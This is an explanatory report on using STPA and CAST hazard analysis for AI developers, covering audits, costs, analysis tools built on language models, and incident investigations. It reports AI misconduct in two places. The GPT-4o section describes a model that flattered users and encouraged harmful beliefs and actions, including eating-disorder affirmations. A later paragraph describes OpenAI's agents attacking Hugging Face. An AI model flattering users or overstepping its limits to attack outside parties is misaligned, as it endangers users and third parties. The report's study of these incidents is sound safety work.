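Analysts tend to stop looking for causes once they find human error, even when they should continue. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the software, which an analyst who blamed the pilots for pressing too hard could have missed.

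The same habit affects lists of hazards. When two contractors listed the hazards of one military system, one wrote "human error" where the other named a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, each of which somebody could change.

### An audit against a standard

Reviewers can also check an analysis against J3307, "STPA Standard for All Industries", which the engineering standards body SAE published in March 2025. SAE issued it because governments and large companies had begun to require STPA and needed a way to define in a contract what counts as an STPA.

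Thomas and Young's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, presented at an MIT workshop in March 2026, describes an audit that used the standard. A government had paid a talented team for several years to apply STPA to an information system whose failure would have serious consequences, but the project was not producing what the sponsor expected. The auditors read the project's plan and results, interviewed the programme office, the team and its neighbours, and scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

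Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3, while two did not apply. The total was 12 points out of a possible 204, or about 6 per cent. The team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of the activities it describes, so a reader who only checked for the right headings could have been misled. Thomas and Young attribute this mainly to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training for the team, and a written plan for reviews, participation and quality control.

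In the team's defence, Thomas and Young point out that the standard did not exist before March 2025. The score measures conformity to the standard, not how many dangers the team found, so a team could score 3 on every item and still leave a controller out of its drawing. Thomas and Young say that the audit answered questions that people might otherwise have answered with "STPA doesn't work". The audit shows that the project was not a fair test of STPA, but it does not show that a team following the standard would have succeeded. If people blame every disappointing STPA on poor execution, no project can count against the method. To find out whether STPA works when teams follow the standard, sponsors would need to compare results from projects with high and low scores.

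Thomas and Young recommend getting training and considering a facilitator. Both have an interest in this advice, since Thomas helped to develop STPA and Young works as a consultant. For high-stakes projects, they would also require certified practitioners, a written plan and a formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer. They warn against handing over a long spreadsheet, because the people who have to act on the findings need someone to pick out the most relevant ones.

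### What completeness can mean

A reviewer can check one kind of completeness by counting. The invented developer's analysis passes because each of its 20 cells contains either an unsafe control action or a reason why there is none. If the analysts use Thomas's four classes of broad scenario, they should have 68 broad scenarios, four for each of the 17 unsafe control actions. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a set of slides on that procedure, lists clear criteria for finding gaps as one of the procedure's advantages and suggests that its formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage.

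Any such count or proof applies only to the control structure the analysts drew. If the next round adds the missing chief executive, with the control action "set the release calendar", the analysis gains four new cells. One of them would read: "The chief executive sets a release calendar when evaluations take longer than the calendar allows between freeze and release [H-1]." This entry is central to the day-7 release, but a reviewer who checked all 20 original cells would not have noticed it was missing.

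A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the drawing of the control structure. Staff and outsiders can both point to what is missing, as they did in the workshops on the welfare system. A reviewer can also take a recent incident that the analysts did not use and trace it through the drawing. If a command or report in the incident has no arrow, the drawing is incomplete.

### Whether two teams would agree

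Human-factors researchers tested STPA and two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, by measuring how closely an analyst's results agreed from one occasion to another and how closely they matched a reference set of risks. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but agreement was only weak to moderate on both measures for all three methods.

The experiment compared analysts with themselves, so it doesn't directly show how much two teams would agree. Two teams bring different knowledge and may draw different boundaries, which suggests that they would agree less, but members of a team can correct each other's lapses. Each of the two contractors with the military system had listed at least one ordinary hazard that the other hadn't, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other.

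*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports better rigour and repeatability as an advantage of its formal procedure. However, the procedure applies only to step four, so two teams with different control structures would apply it to different loops. A sponsor worried about this could have two analysts draw the control structure separately and compare the drawings before either begins the tables. This costs little, and the analysts can ask the staff about each difference.

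### When an analysis goes out of date

If every new version made the developer's analysis out of date, an analysis that took longer than the illustrative 7-day cycle could never be current. Most new versions need not have this effect, because the analysis describes the commands, feedback and responsibilities around the model, and these can stay the same while the model changes. The analysts need to reopen it when a change affects something they wrote down, for example when:

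- customers can connect the model to equipment that it did not control before;
- the company adds a program that can block a release, which is a new controller;
- evaluations take 14 days instead of 10, or a model starts to score the answers;
- a version scores more than 15 points above the previous one and the release board's rule assumed that this would not happen.

A change elsewhere can also turn a safe command into an unsafe one. In one of Klein and colleagues' scenarios, engineers release a version that no longer needs a supporting service, and somebody switches the service off. Later a bug forces them to go back to the earlier version, which cannot restart without the service. The command to go back is unchanged, but an analysis that relied on it as a remedy is now wrong. Much the same happened at Moerdijk, where nobody repeated a test after the catalyst's composition changed.

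Good records make it easier to find what a change affects. Mylius points out that analysts can look up the control actions a change touches, follow the links to the unsafe control actions and scenarios, and revise the parts of a safety case that depend on them. He expects this to take less effort than searching through prose, but he has not measured it. The links help only if somebody tells the analysts about the change, so a reviewer should look for the date of the analysis, the version of the system it covers, and a list of its assumptions with the name of the person who monitors each one.

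### What it costs

The best-known figure for the effort STPA takes comes from Google. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service and found defects, and that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". His source is a 2021 Google publication by Falzone and Thomas, so the claim comes from the company and a developer of the method. The effort is easier to verify than the benefit, which depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. But the effort is also unclear, because the pilot took five person-months if "part-time" meant half of each week and two if it meant one day a week.

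Later figures from Google are mostly lower. The USENIX article reports "engineer-weeks" for each analysis and hundreds of scenarios found across several systems. Klein and colleagues put the road-closure analysis at 26 hours of software engineers' time, and estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent the map only the differences. If a command to add a closure was lost, the next list would match the previous one, so the system would never resend the command. The system needed feedback from the map on which closures it was showing.

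Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, applied STPA to a Google programme that selects training material on generative AI for staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. The changes they proposed included better status reports to the company's leaders and stronger support from them in return. Ram and Holthaus call the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

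Kim's slides on applying STPA to subsea systems cite an STPA of a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. Two people worked on it for three months and found so many flaws that the owners delayed deployment for six months to fix them. An STPA budget should cover repairs as well as analysis.

| Analysis | Effort | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Google service reliability (pilot) | Two engineers, part-time, five months | Google, through Mylius |
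| Google Maps road closures | 26 hours | Klein and colleagues, Google staff |
| Google's generative AI training programme | About 50 hours across three people | Ram and Holthaus, Google staff |
| US missile defence | Two people, three months | Kim, citing a 2006 paper |
| Aircraft flown by AI, before flight tests | About one to two weeks | Thomas and Young |
| One boundary of the image generators | 10 to 12 hours | Rismani and colleagues |

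These figures come mostly from people who favour the method, and they cover systems of very different sizes. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA proved much cheaper than older methods, but give no amounts.

Training adds to the cost. Thomas and Young suggest two to five days of teaching before a first project with a facilitator. Holthaus reports that only about half the people who registered for Google's first three-day workshop turned up, and that most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google then began to build a course of short videos that engineers watch while starting to analyse their own system.

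Mylius proposes a pilot for AI developers that would measure the cost directly. One or two people would choose a single threat model, learn the method and interview staff to build the control structure. Learning the method would take a few weeks if they already work in system safety. They would then list unsafe control actions and scenarios and compare these with the risks the company's current methods had found. If they found something new, the company would assess it, design a remedy and repeat the analysis. The analysts would record their hours and compare the total with the number and severity of the new scenarios.

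Limiting the pilot to one threat saves work mainly from step three onward, because the analysts still need to model a detailed control structure in step two. For a fair comparison, the company would also have to give another pair of people the same number of hours to apply its existing method.

### Analyses written with language models

Filling in the tables is slow and repetitive, and language models can do it quickly. Mylius argues that a model can contribute more reliably to small, well-defined steps than to an open-ended search for risks, though he notes that this is true of any systematic method. He also cites other researchers who warn people to treat safety arguments written by language models as experimental until research shows that they are valid.

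*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary code. The model reads a description of a system and proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. This prevents the model from skipping a slot, but a controller that the model never proposed gets no slots. When one model's answers broke off in eight slots, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and logged the fault. A reviewer who only counted filled slots would have mistaken these for the model's decisions.

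Without rules, such tools cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, give a confident verdict from a single model, and keep no record of which prompt produced which entry. Tetteh and colleagues' tool checks for several of these errors automatically. For example, it rejects words such as "adequate" and "timely" in a constraint. It can't check whether a well-phrased entry is true of the system.

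The number of unsafe control actions in an analysis depends heavily on which model produces it. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeated runs of the same model gave similar totals. A longer list may contain more real dangers, or it may only divide the same dangers more finely.

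Comparing the content of two lists was harder. The tool first matched entries by label, so it reported total disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names. Matching by shared words worked better, but matching by meaning paired 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Anyone who reports how closely two analyses agree, whether people or models wrote them, should therefore state the matching rule.

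The July paper also applies STPA to the tool itself, which Tetteh and colleagues call meta-STPA. The controllers are the language model, the checking programs, the component that compares several models, the gate that controls whether a report can be released, and the engineer on call. Asking the four questions about their actions identifies hazards such as an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

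This analysis leads to 29 rules. Twenty-one "Tool Principles" govern what the model writes. For example, it must cover all four types of unsafe control action, avoid inventing standards, make every constraint testable and state what it has not covered. Eight "Meta-Safety Principles" govern the system around the model, including logs, fixed model versions and protection against doctored input.

To test the rules, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Putting the 21 Tool Principles in the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Adding the other eight rules made no measurable difference, as they expected, because answering a single question does not involve logs or release gates.

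They also had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would produce the same rules again. A pair of strong models produced text matching 18 of the 21 Tool Principles and all eight Meta-Safety Principles, and a weaker pair matched 12 and three. The strong pair also matched all eight when analysing a code-review tool. But the prompt contained the eight principles both times, so the models could have been repeating them. When the prompt contained no principles, the weaker pair still matched an average of nearly five of the eight, which is better evidence that the analysis itself can produce them. Analyses of the braking system matched almost none, even with the principles in the prompt.

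A program that searches for key phrases found all these matches. When Tetteh and colleagues had a language model judge the same texts, its judgements agreed only moderately with the program's results. More rules had seemed to bring more matches in an earlier test, but they report that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under stricter conditions. No practising safety engineers have yet scored the tool's analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues say a qualified reviewer must still check them for missing dangers and wrongly judged severity.

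## Investigating AI incidents with the same model

After an incident, investigators can use control loops to explain what happened. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) examines how a loss happened, while STPA examines the many ways it could happen. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST among four systems methods that safety researchers have used widely since the turn of the century to analyse accidents.

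A CAST can also test an earlier STPA by examining why it did not prevent an incident, and the remedy depends on the reason. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook on the method, gives three possible reasons: the analysts missed the scenario, they found it but nobody put an effective control in place, or the system changed after they finished.

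### The five steps

Investigators first define the system, the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint, and list the events in order without drawing conclusions. They also note which controls existed to prevent this kind of loss. Next they draw the control structure as it was at the time of the incident.

In the third step, investigators start with the controller nearest to the process and work upward. For each controller, they record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, its mistaken beliefs and the circumstances in which it acted. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson tells investigators to assume that people were trying to do the right thing, and treats phrases such as "she should have" as signs of hindsight bias. Investigators have to explain why each decision made sense to the person who made it.

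The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* illustrate this step with Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short, believing they were on runway 22. The two runways looked very similar from the aircraft's position, it was dark, and the crew's chart did not show that the taxi route had changed during construction work. The airline had received a faxed notice about the airport but left it out of the crew's flight papers because it relied on the airport's broadcast to pilots for such notices. The air traffic controller did not include all of them.

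In the fourth step, investigators look for flaws that affect several controllers, such as poor coordination, a weak system for sharing safety information, a culture that accepts risk, or gradual change in the system and its surroundings. Finally, they recommend improvements, each of which needs somebody responsible for it and feedback on whether it worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and received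 them.

By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short account that week and a longer one on 2 May. OpenAI did not use CAST, so the analysis below is reconstructed from those two accounts.

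OpenAI does not report any injuries, but it acknowledges risks to mental health and risks of emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. A suitable hazard is therefore that a version in public use encourages beliefs or actions that could harm users. The constraint was already in writing, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a CAST has to explain why nothing enforced it.

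The model is at the bottom of the control structure. Training staff shape it through reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. Other staff then evaluate the candidate version, and experts test it by hand. In an A/B test, a few users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Somebody then decides whether to launch. The table is organized by these tasks because OpenAI refers to everyone involved as "we".

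| Controller or source of feedback | What it knew | What it did | Why this could have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Each planned change had looked beneficial on its own | Combined the changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong |
| Evaluation staff | Tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of behaviour, generally looked good | Reported good results | No launch test measured sycophancy |
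| Safety evaluators | Results concerned mainly malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide | Did not block the update | Flattery was outside the checks that could stop a launch |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | Raised doubts, some of them about tone and style | OpenAI does not say whether anyone had asked them to look for flattery |
| Whoever approved the launch | Good test results, a favourable A/B test and the testers' doubts | Launched the update | The only contrary evidence was subjective |

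In Thomas's classification of scenarios, the evaluations were unsafe feedback, because the results did not show that the version was sycophantic. The testers' doubts were an incomplete warning, but they reached the people deciding on the launch, who went ahead anyway. Better tests would have addressed the first problem, while the second was in how the company weighed conflicting evidence. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users and that this was the wrong decision.

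### Flaws across OpenAI's structure

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update could therefore go wrong without any reward signal breaking. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI presents this explanation as a belief and does not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

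The launch process also lacked an independent check on those ratings. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update, and lists the same kind of data among its A/B test measures. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on both, and adding more users to the tests would not have solved this. OpenAI does not draw this connection, but it admits that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

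Coordination was also weak. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's attitudes. But none of this work had become part of the launch process. Staff evaluated hallucination (making things up) and deception, but mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a launch.

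Meanwhile, people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI writes that it had not seen as much a year earlier. An overly agreeable answer can do more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone choosing an essay title. OpenAI's checks had not kept up with this change.

For the fifth step, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
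- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its other evaluations;
- give more weight to testing by hand;
- sometimes offer a version to volunteers before its general release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise directly addresses the decision to launch. But the list does not specify who will decide when testers' judgments conflict with measurements, or how the company will find out whether the changes worked. A CAST analysis should cover both, and an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI settled them internally.

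### Where the public record stops

OpenAI's longer account made most of this analysis possible. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it did not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to launch despite them. An investigator with only the earlier account would have concluded that the problem lay in training. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had called that account "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025*, he welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

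People can end an investigation at a point that suits them. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson warns that a declared root cause can be used to direct attention away from powerful interests. She cites Boeing's chief executive, who described the two 737 MAX crashes as a chain of events that a software fix could break. She raises competition with Airbus and the regulator's resources as possible factors, but admits that she was speculating before the accident reports came out. Nothing in OpenAI's first account shows an intention to deflect attention, and the company supplied much of the missing information within days.

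Even the second account leaves questions that a CAST would need to answer.

| Open question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Who approved the launch, and were they also responsible for the release date? | The approval, with names and roles |
| What exactly did the testers report, and did their own words reach the people deciding? | The testers' notes and the summary prepared for the decision |
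| How many users were in the A/B test, for how long, and how clear was their preference? | The test plan and results as they stood before launch |
| Had testers expressed similar doubts about earlier updates? | Notes from those updates, including the successful ones |
| What convinced staff on 27 April that the update was a problem? | Monitoring data and messages from that weekend |

### The Software Engineering Institute's hundred incidents

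Investigators can also compare incidents across many companies. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) compares 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. In each case, AI played a meaningful part and somebody suffered or narrowly escaped tangible harm. Walsh and Schulker did the work at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department funded it, according to an earlier version of their slides (Walsh, Schulker and Davison, 2025).

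The 100 cases involved seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from systems that move, such as vehicles, but also from medical software. A common cause was failing to keep a minimum distance from something, much like the aviation hazard in the STPA Handbook. People also frequently lost freedom, income or benefits. This happened mostly when software that informs decisions in courts, workplaces and social services imposed a sanction or withheld a benefit.

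Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, scenarios and solutions may be. A developer could therefore take its first list of hazards from existing fields and put more effort into steps three and four. The counts do not show how often AI causes each kind of harm, because the database holds only what people chose to report and the selection leaves out cases where harm was possible but not imminent.

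They then carried out a CAST of one entry. A health system used a model to decide which patients should join a programme of extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score joined automatically, and doctors assessed those between the 55th and 97th. The model used insurance claims to predict future costs, which served as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are. Researchers later found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

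Walsh and Schulker's control structure has patients at the bottom, with the algorithm, doctors, administrators and engineers above them. The engineers chose to predict costs because they knew little of the medical and social context. The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see. The doctors trusted its scores and showed a similar bias in their own assessments. Nobody received feedback on how the model's decisions affected different groups. Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results. They also suggest that doctors could decide with the model's advice, but note that this would work only if the doctors did not share its bias.

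Two entries need more work. The safety constraint requires the system to enrol high-risk patients, but the programme had too few places for all of them. A better constraint would be that a sicker patient must not lose a place to a healthier one. Walsh and Schulker also partly attribute the engineers' choice to the lack of a better measure of need, but then recommend one. The explanation and the recommendation could both be right if the engineers had no data on chronic conditions at the time, but only the engineers or their records could confirm that.

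### Google's misnamed cities

Google has published a CAST analysis of an incident alongside an ordinary root-cause analysis. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) is about a bad data import into Google Maps, which AI played no part in causing. Google had imported a US census dataset that named cities in its own way, so users saw names such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". Users reported the errors on Reddit and elsewhere. Staff corrected some names by hand before engineers restored the earlier data.

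The root-cause analysis found that the tool specialists used to evaluate the data could not detect wrong city names, and that the import policy did not specify which states they should check. Four states showed no problems, while six others contained misnamed cities. The remedies included flagging special characters, always checking prominent cities such as Indianapolis, and having a special team review datasets that could affect search in Maps.

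The CAST asked what the people involved had believed.

| Question | Root-cause analysis | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Why did wrong names enter Maps? | The tool could not detect them, and the policy had no rule for choosing states | The import team believed its policy would catch any problem, because earlier datasets had been more uniform and it had never imported census data on cities |
| Why did they stay there? | No root cause concerns this | Engineers thought they did not need to restore the old data, the scale was unclear, and responsibility was split between them and the import team |
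| What had changed over time? | No root cause concerns this | Datasets had grown, which weakened the evaluation, its tool and the response to incidents |

The root-cause fixes are easy and specific. A check for brackets, for example, would have caught "(balance)". But these fixes would help less with the next unfamiliar dataset, whose errors might look different. The CAST also explains why the response was slow, which affected how long users saw the wrong names. Response time matters in the GPT-4o case too, but OpenAI describes how quickly it acted after Sunday and says little about what its staff saw on Friday and Saturday.

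Barroso summarises the difference by calling root-cause analysis "technical only", which is unfair because the analysis in his own example included two organisational changes, a written policy on sampling and a special review team. The comparison is also informal. Google's staff had written their root-cause analysis by the end of the incident, so the CAST could build on its findings, and the slides do not report how many hours each took.

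### What investigators need from a developer

When Leveson analysed the Moerdijk explosion, the official investigation was over and she could no longer obtain much of the information a CAST needs. When she couldn't answer a question, she recorded it as one the investigators could have asked. Companies should therefore start a CAST during the investigation, while people still remember what they believed at the time and before anyone deletes messages or overwrites dashboards.

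An AI developer would need to keep dated, versioned records of the evaluation results as decision-makers saw them, approvals and overrides, changes to reward signals and system prompts, and alerts staff received after launch. Logs of the model's behavior are not enough, because they do not show what anyone knew about it. Interviews matter as much as logs, and people speak more freely if the investigators are not looking for someone to punish. Ecosyste.ms also advises that the investigating team be independent of the managers of the group where the incident happened and report to a higher level.

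An incident in July 2026 shows why the dates matter. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August into the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. For a CAST, investigators would need similar access to the people supervising the agents. They would ask what those people could see between 11 and 20 July, who received Hugging Face's disclosure, and whether the two companies had a way to share warnings directly.

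### Does hindsight make every structure look flawed?

An obvious objection to CAST is that investigators will always find a flaw, because STAMP attributes every accident to inadequate control and knowing the outcome shows them where to look. *Improving learning through interactive case studies* adds that people can't "unknow" information, so being aware of hindsight bias may help less than being aware of other biases.

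The objection holds for the general finding that "the control structure was inadequate", because a developer already knows that from the incident. More specific findings can be true or false whatever the outcome. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy on 24 April 2025. This would have been just as true if no user had complained, and an investigator can check it against records from before the launch.

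OpenAI's statement that it should have paid closer attention to its testers is harder to defend because it relies on hindsight. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If testers had felt uneasy about most of them and most had turned out well, their unease this time was weak evidence and the decision to launch was ordinary. If they had rarely felt uneasy before, it was a stronger warning. OpenAI has not published data comparing testers' concerns about earlier updates with how those updates turned out.

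CAST protects operators from hindsight bias better than it protects managers. Investigators usually know much about what a pilot could see, but they may infer a manager's beliefs from the outcome. For example, the course notes on the Comair crash list among the airline's mistaken beliefs that its tactics for promoting corporate strategy were unrelated to safety, but give no evidence that anyone at the airline believed this. An investigator can limit the problem by marking each belief as documented, reported in an interview or inferred.

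Recommendations need a similar check. A rule that blocks a launch whenever a tester has doubts would have stopped the April update, but it might also stop many harmless ones. To estimate how many, a developer has to keep the same records for launches that go well.

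## STPA compared with fault trees and other component methods

A developer that records its good launches as well as its bad ones can estimate how often a launch goes wrong. An engineer can combine such estimates in a fault tree to get a probability, which STPA does not provide. But STPA's supporters claim that it helps analysts find dangers that fault trees and FMEA miss.

### The release decision as a fault tree

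The unwanted event at the top of the tree is the public release of a version whose capabilities exceed its safeguards. An AND gate beneath it joins two events: the new version crosses the threshold that the safeguards cover, and the evaluation misses the crossing. All the figures here are illustrative. The chance of a first crossing is 0.1 for each release, and the chance that the evaluation misses it is 0.05. The tree gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one release in 200. With a release every 7 days, that is about once in four years, if the developer strengthens its safeguards after each crossing.

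This calculation would be right for a company whose release board sees each version's own result. In the example, the board's latest result is two versions old. When a version first crosses the threshold, the result the board sees is still below it, so the board approves the release even if the evaluation never makes a mistake. The true figure is 0.1, 20 times higher, and the developer should expect the hazard about once every ten weeks.

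The incomplete tree also points to the wrong remedy. Better tests would change nothing at release in this company, but managers might pay for them because, according to the tree, halving the evaluation's miss rate would halve the risk.

The engineer can repair the tree with one more event. Let p be the chance of a crossing, m the chance that the evaluation misses it, and s the chance that the board's result belongs to an earlier version. Then

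P = p × (s + (1 − s) × m)

With s = 0 the formula gives the original 0.005, and with s = 1 it gives 0.1. Fault tree analysis allows this event. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, describe the method's second step as finding the "events or conditions" behind the unwanted event, and an out-of-date result is a condition.

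The important difference is therefore whether a method prompts the analyst to look for the event. An engineer building a fault tree asks how the board could approve a dangerous version, and may stop at "the evaluation missed it". An FMEA would list ways the evaluation could fail, such as missing a capability or finishing late, but this evaluation is accurate and on schedule. STPA requires the analyst to consider late feedback in every control loop, and Thomas's procedure also requires asking how the feedback could mislead if nothing has failed. These prompts help only if the analyst finds out how long an evaluation takes, and an engineer who already knew the schedule might add the event to a fault tree without them.

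### A controlled experiment with students

The invented example contains this flaw by design, so it can't show how often fault trees miss such flaws in practice. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment comparing the three methods, and knew of no earlier one. At the University of Stuttgart, they randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software that controls train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft system that warns pilots about nearby traffic.

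Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. They did not know what the experimenters expected to find.

| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
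| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both other methods but took longer, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The students rated all three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call fault trees and FMEA more efficient because those methods took less time. But measured by share of requirements per hour, STPA yielded about 10 per cent more than FMEA and about 45 per cent more than fault trees.

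The experiment had 21 participants, but the students in each group merged their requirements into one list, so the figures for effectiveness rest on only nine lists, three for each method. The three shares in the top row add up to exactly 100 per cent, so either no requirement appeared on two lists, which seems unlikely, or the experimenters counted duplicates separately. If they did, the row shows which method produced the most entries, but not which produced entries that the others missed.

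For the second row, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favor a method built on her theory. They also didn't compare the requirements with past accidents in such systems, so a trivial requirement counted as much as a vital one.

Wang and Wagner (2018) did not develop STPA, but they had worked on it. They write that they had proposed STPA in 2016 for agile development, in which programmers build software in short rounds. One of the three people in their pilot study was a student who was building software for STPA. A book by Abdulkhaleq deals with the gap between STPA and ordinary software development.

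### Two analysts and a car that brakes by itself

The closest result comes from researchers who had not helped develop STPA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, wanted an independent test because people involved in developing STPA had done the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. They chose a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already published an STPA of it. Beer, who had worked in software testing for about 25 years, then did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results.

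The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Thirteen of the FMEA's hazards matched STPA hazards and eight did not. According to the paper's text, nine hazards appeared only in the STPA, but its table of matches shows 11, because two of the STPA's hazards each cover two of the FMEA's.

Only the STPA list includes the car braking for no reason because of a false signal, a hazard that analysts reach directly by asking when giving a command would be unsafe. Only the FMEA list includes an attacker who impersonates a sensor and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Some of these differences may just be differences in wording. For example, the paper counts "incorrect input from object detection system" in one list and "erroneous radar and camera" in the other as separate hazards, although they look nearly the same. Tetteh and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared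 lists written by language models.

Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference between the kinds of hazard that STPA and FMEA identified. Both lists contained many software hazards, which contradicts claims that FMEA cannot find them. The STPA was better at identifying causes. It repeatedly listed late signals as a cause of hazards, while the FMEA covered communication problems less often and in less detail. The invented developer's stale result is a cause of this kind.

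Neither analysis identified a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but the driver has to decide whether to respond to the warning. Their STPA had three controllers, all parts of the car. Leveson and Thomas would probably have added the driver as a fourth and looked for the driver's unsafe control actions. The comparison therefore tests STPA as a careful newcomer might use it, and the analysis missed a type of hazard that STPA's developers say it is good at finding.

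A different person used each method, and Beer had far more experience than the other analyst, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The two analyses took about the same time, but this is an estimate made afterwards. The study concludes that the methods complemented each other, since each missed hazards that the other found.

### Comparisons by STPA's developers

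STPA's advantage is clearer in comparisons involving its developers. According to Sulaman and colleagues, a team including Leveson and Thomas used STPA to reanalyse a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station and that engineers had certified using fault trees. The team found all the causes in those trees and others, including flaws in software and system design. Another team that included Leveson studied a procedure for aircraft to change altitude over oceans and identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a third comparison, also by Leveson, Thomas and others, in which STPA of an aircraft's wheel brakes revealed hazards that the industry's standard process had omitted.

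In the spacecraft and altitude cases, the STPA came after the official analysis, so it had the advantage that any second search has. In a fairer test, another team would have drawn new fault trees from the same documents in the same number of hours.

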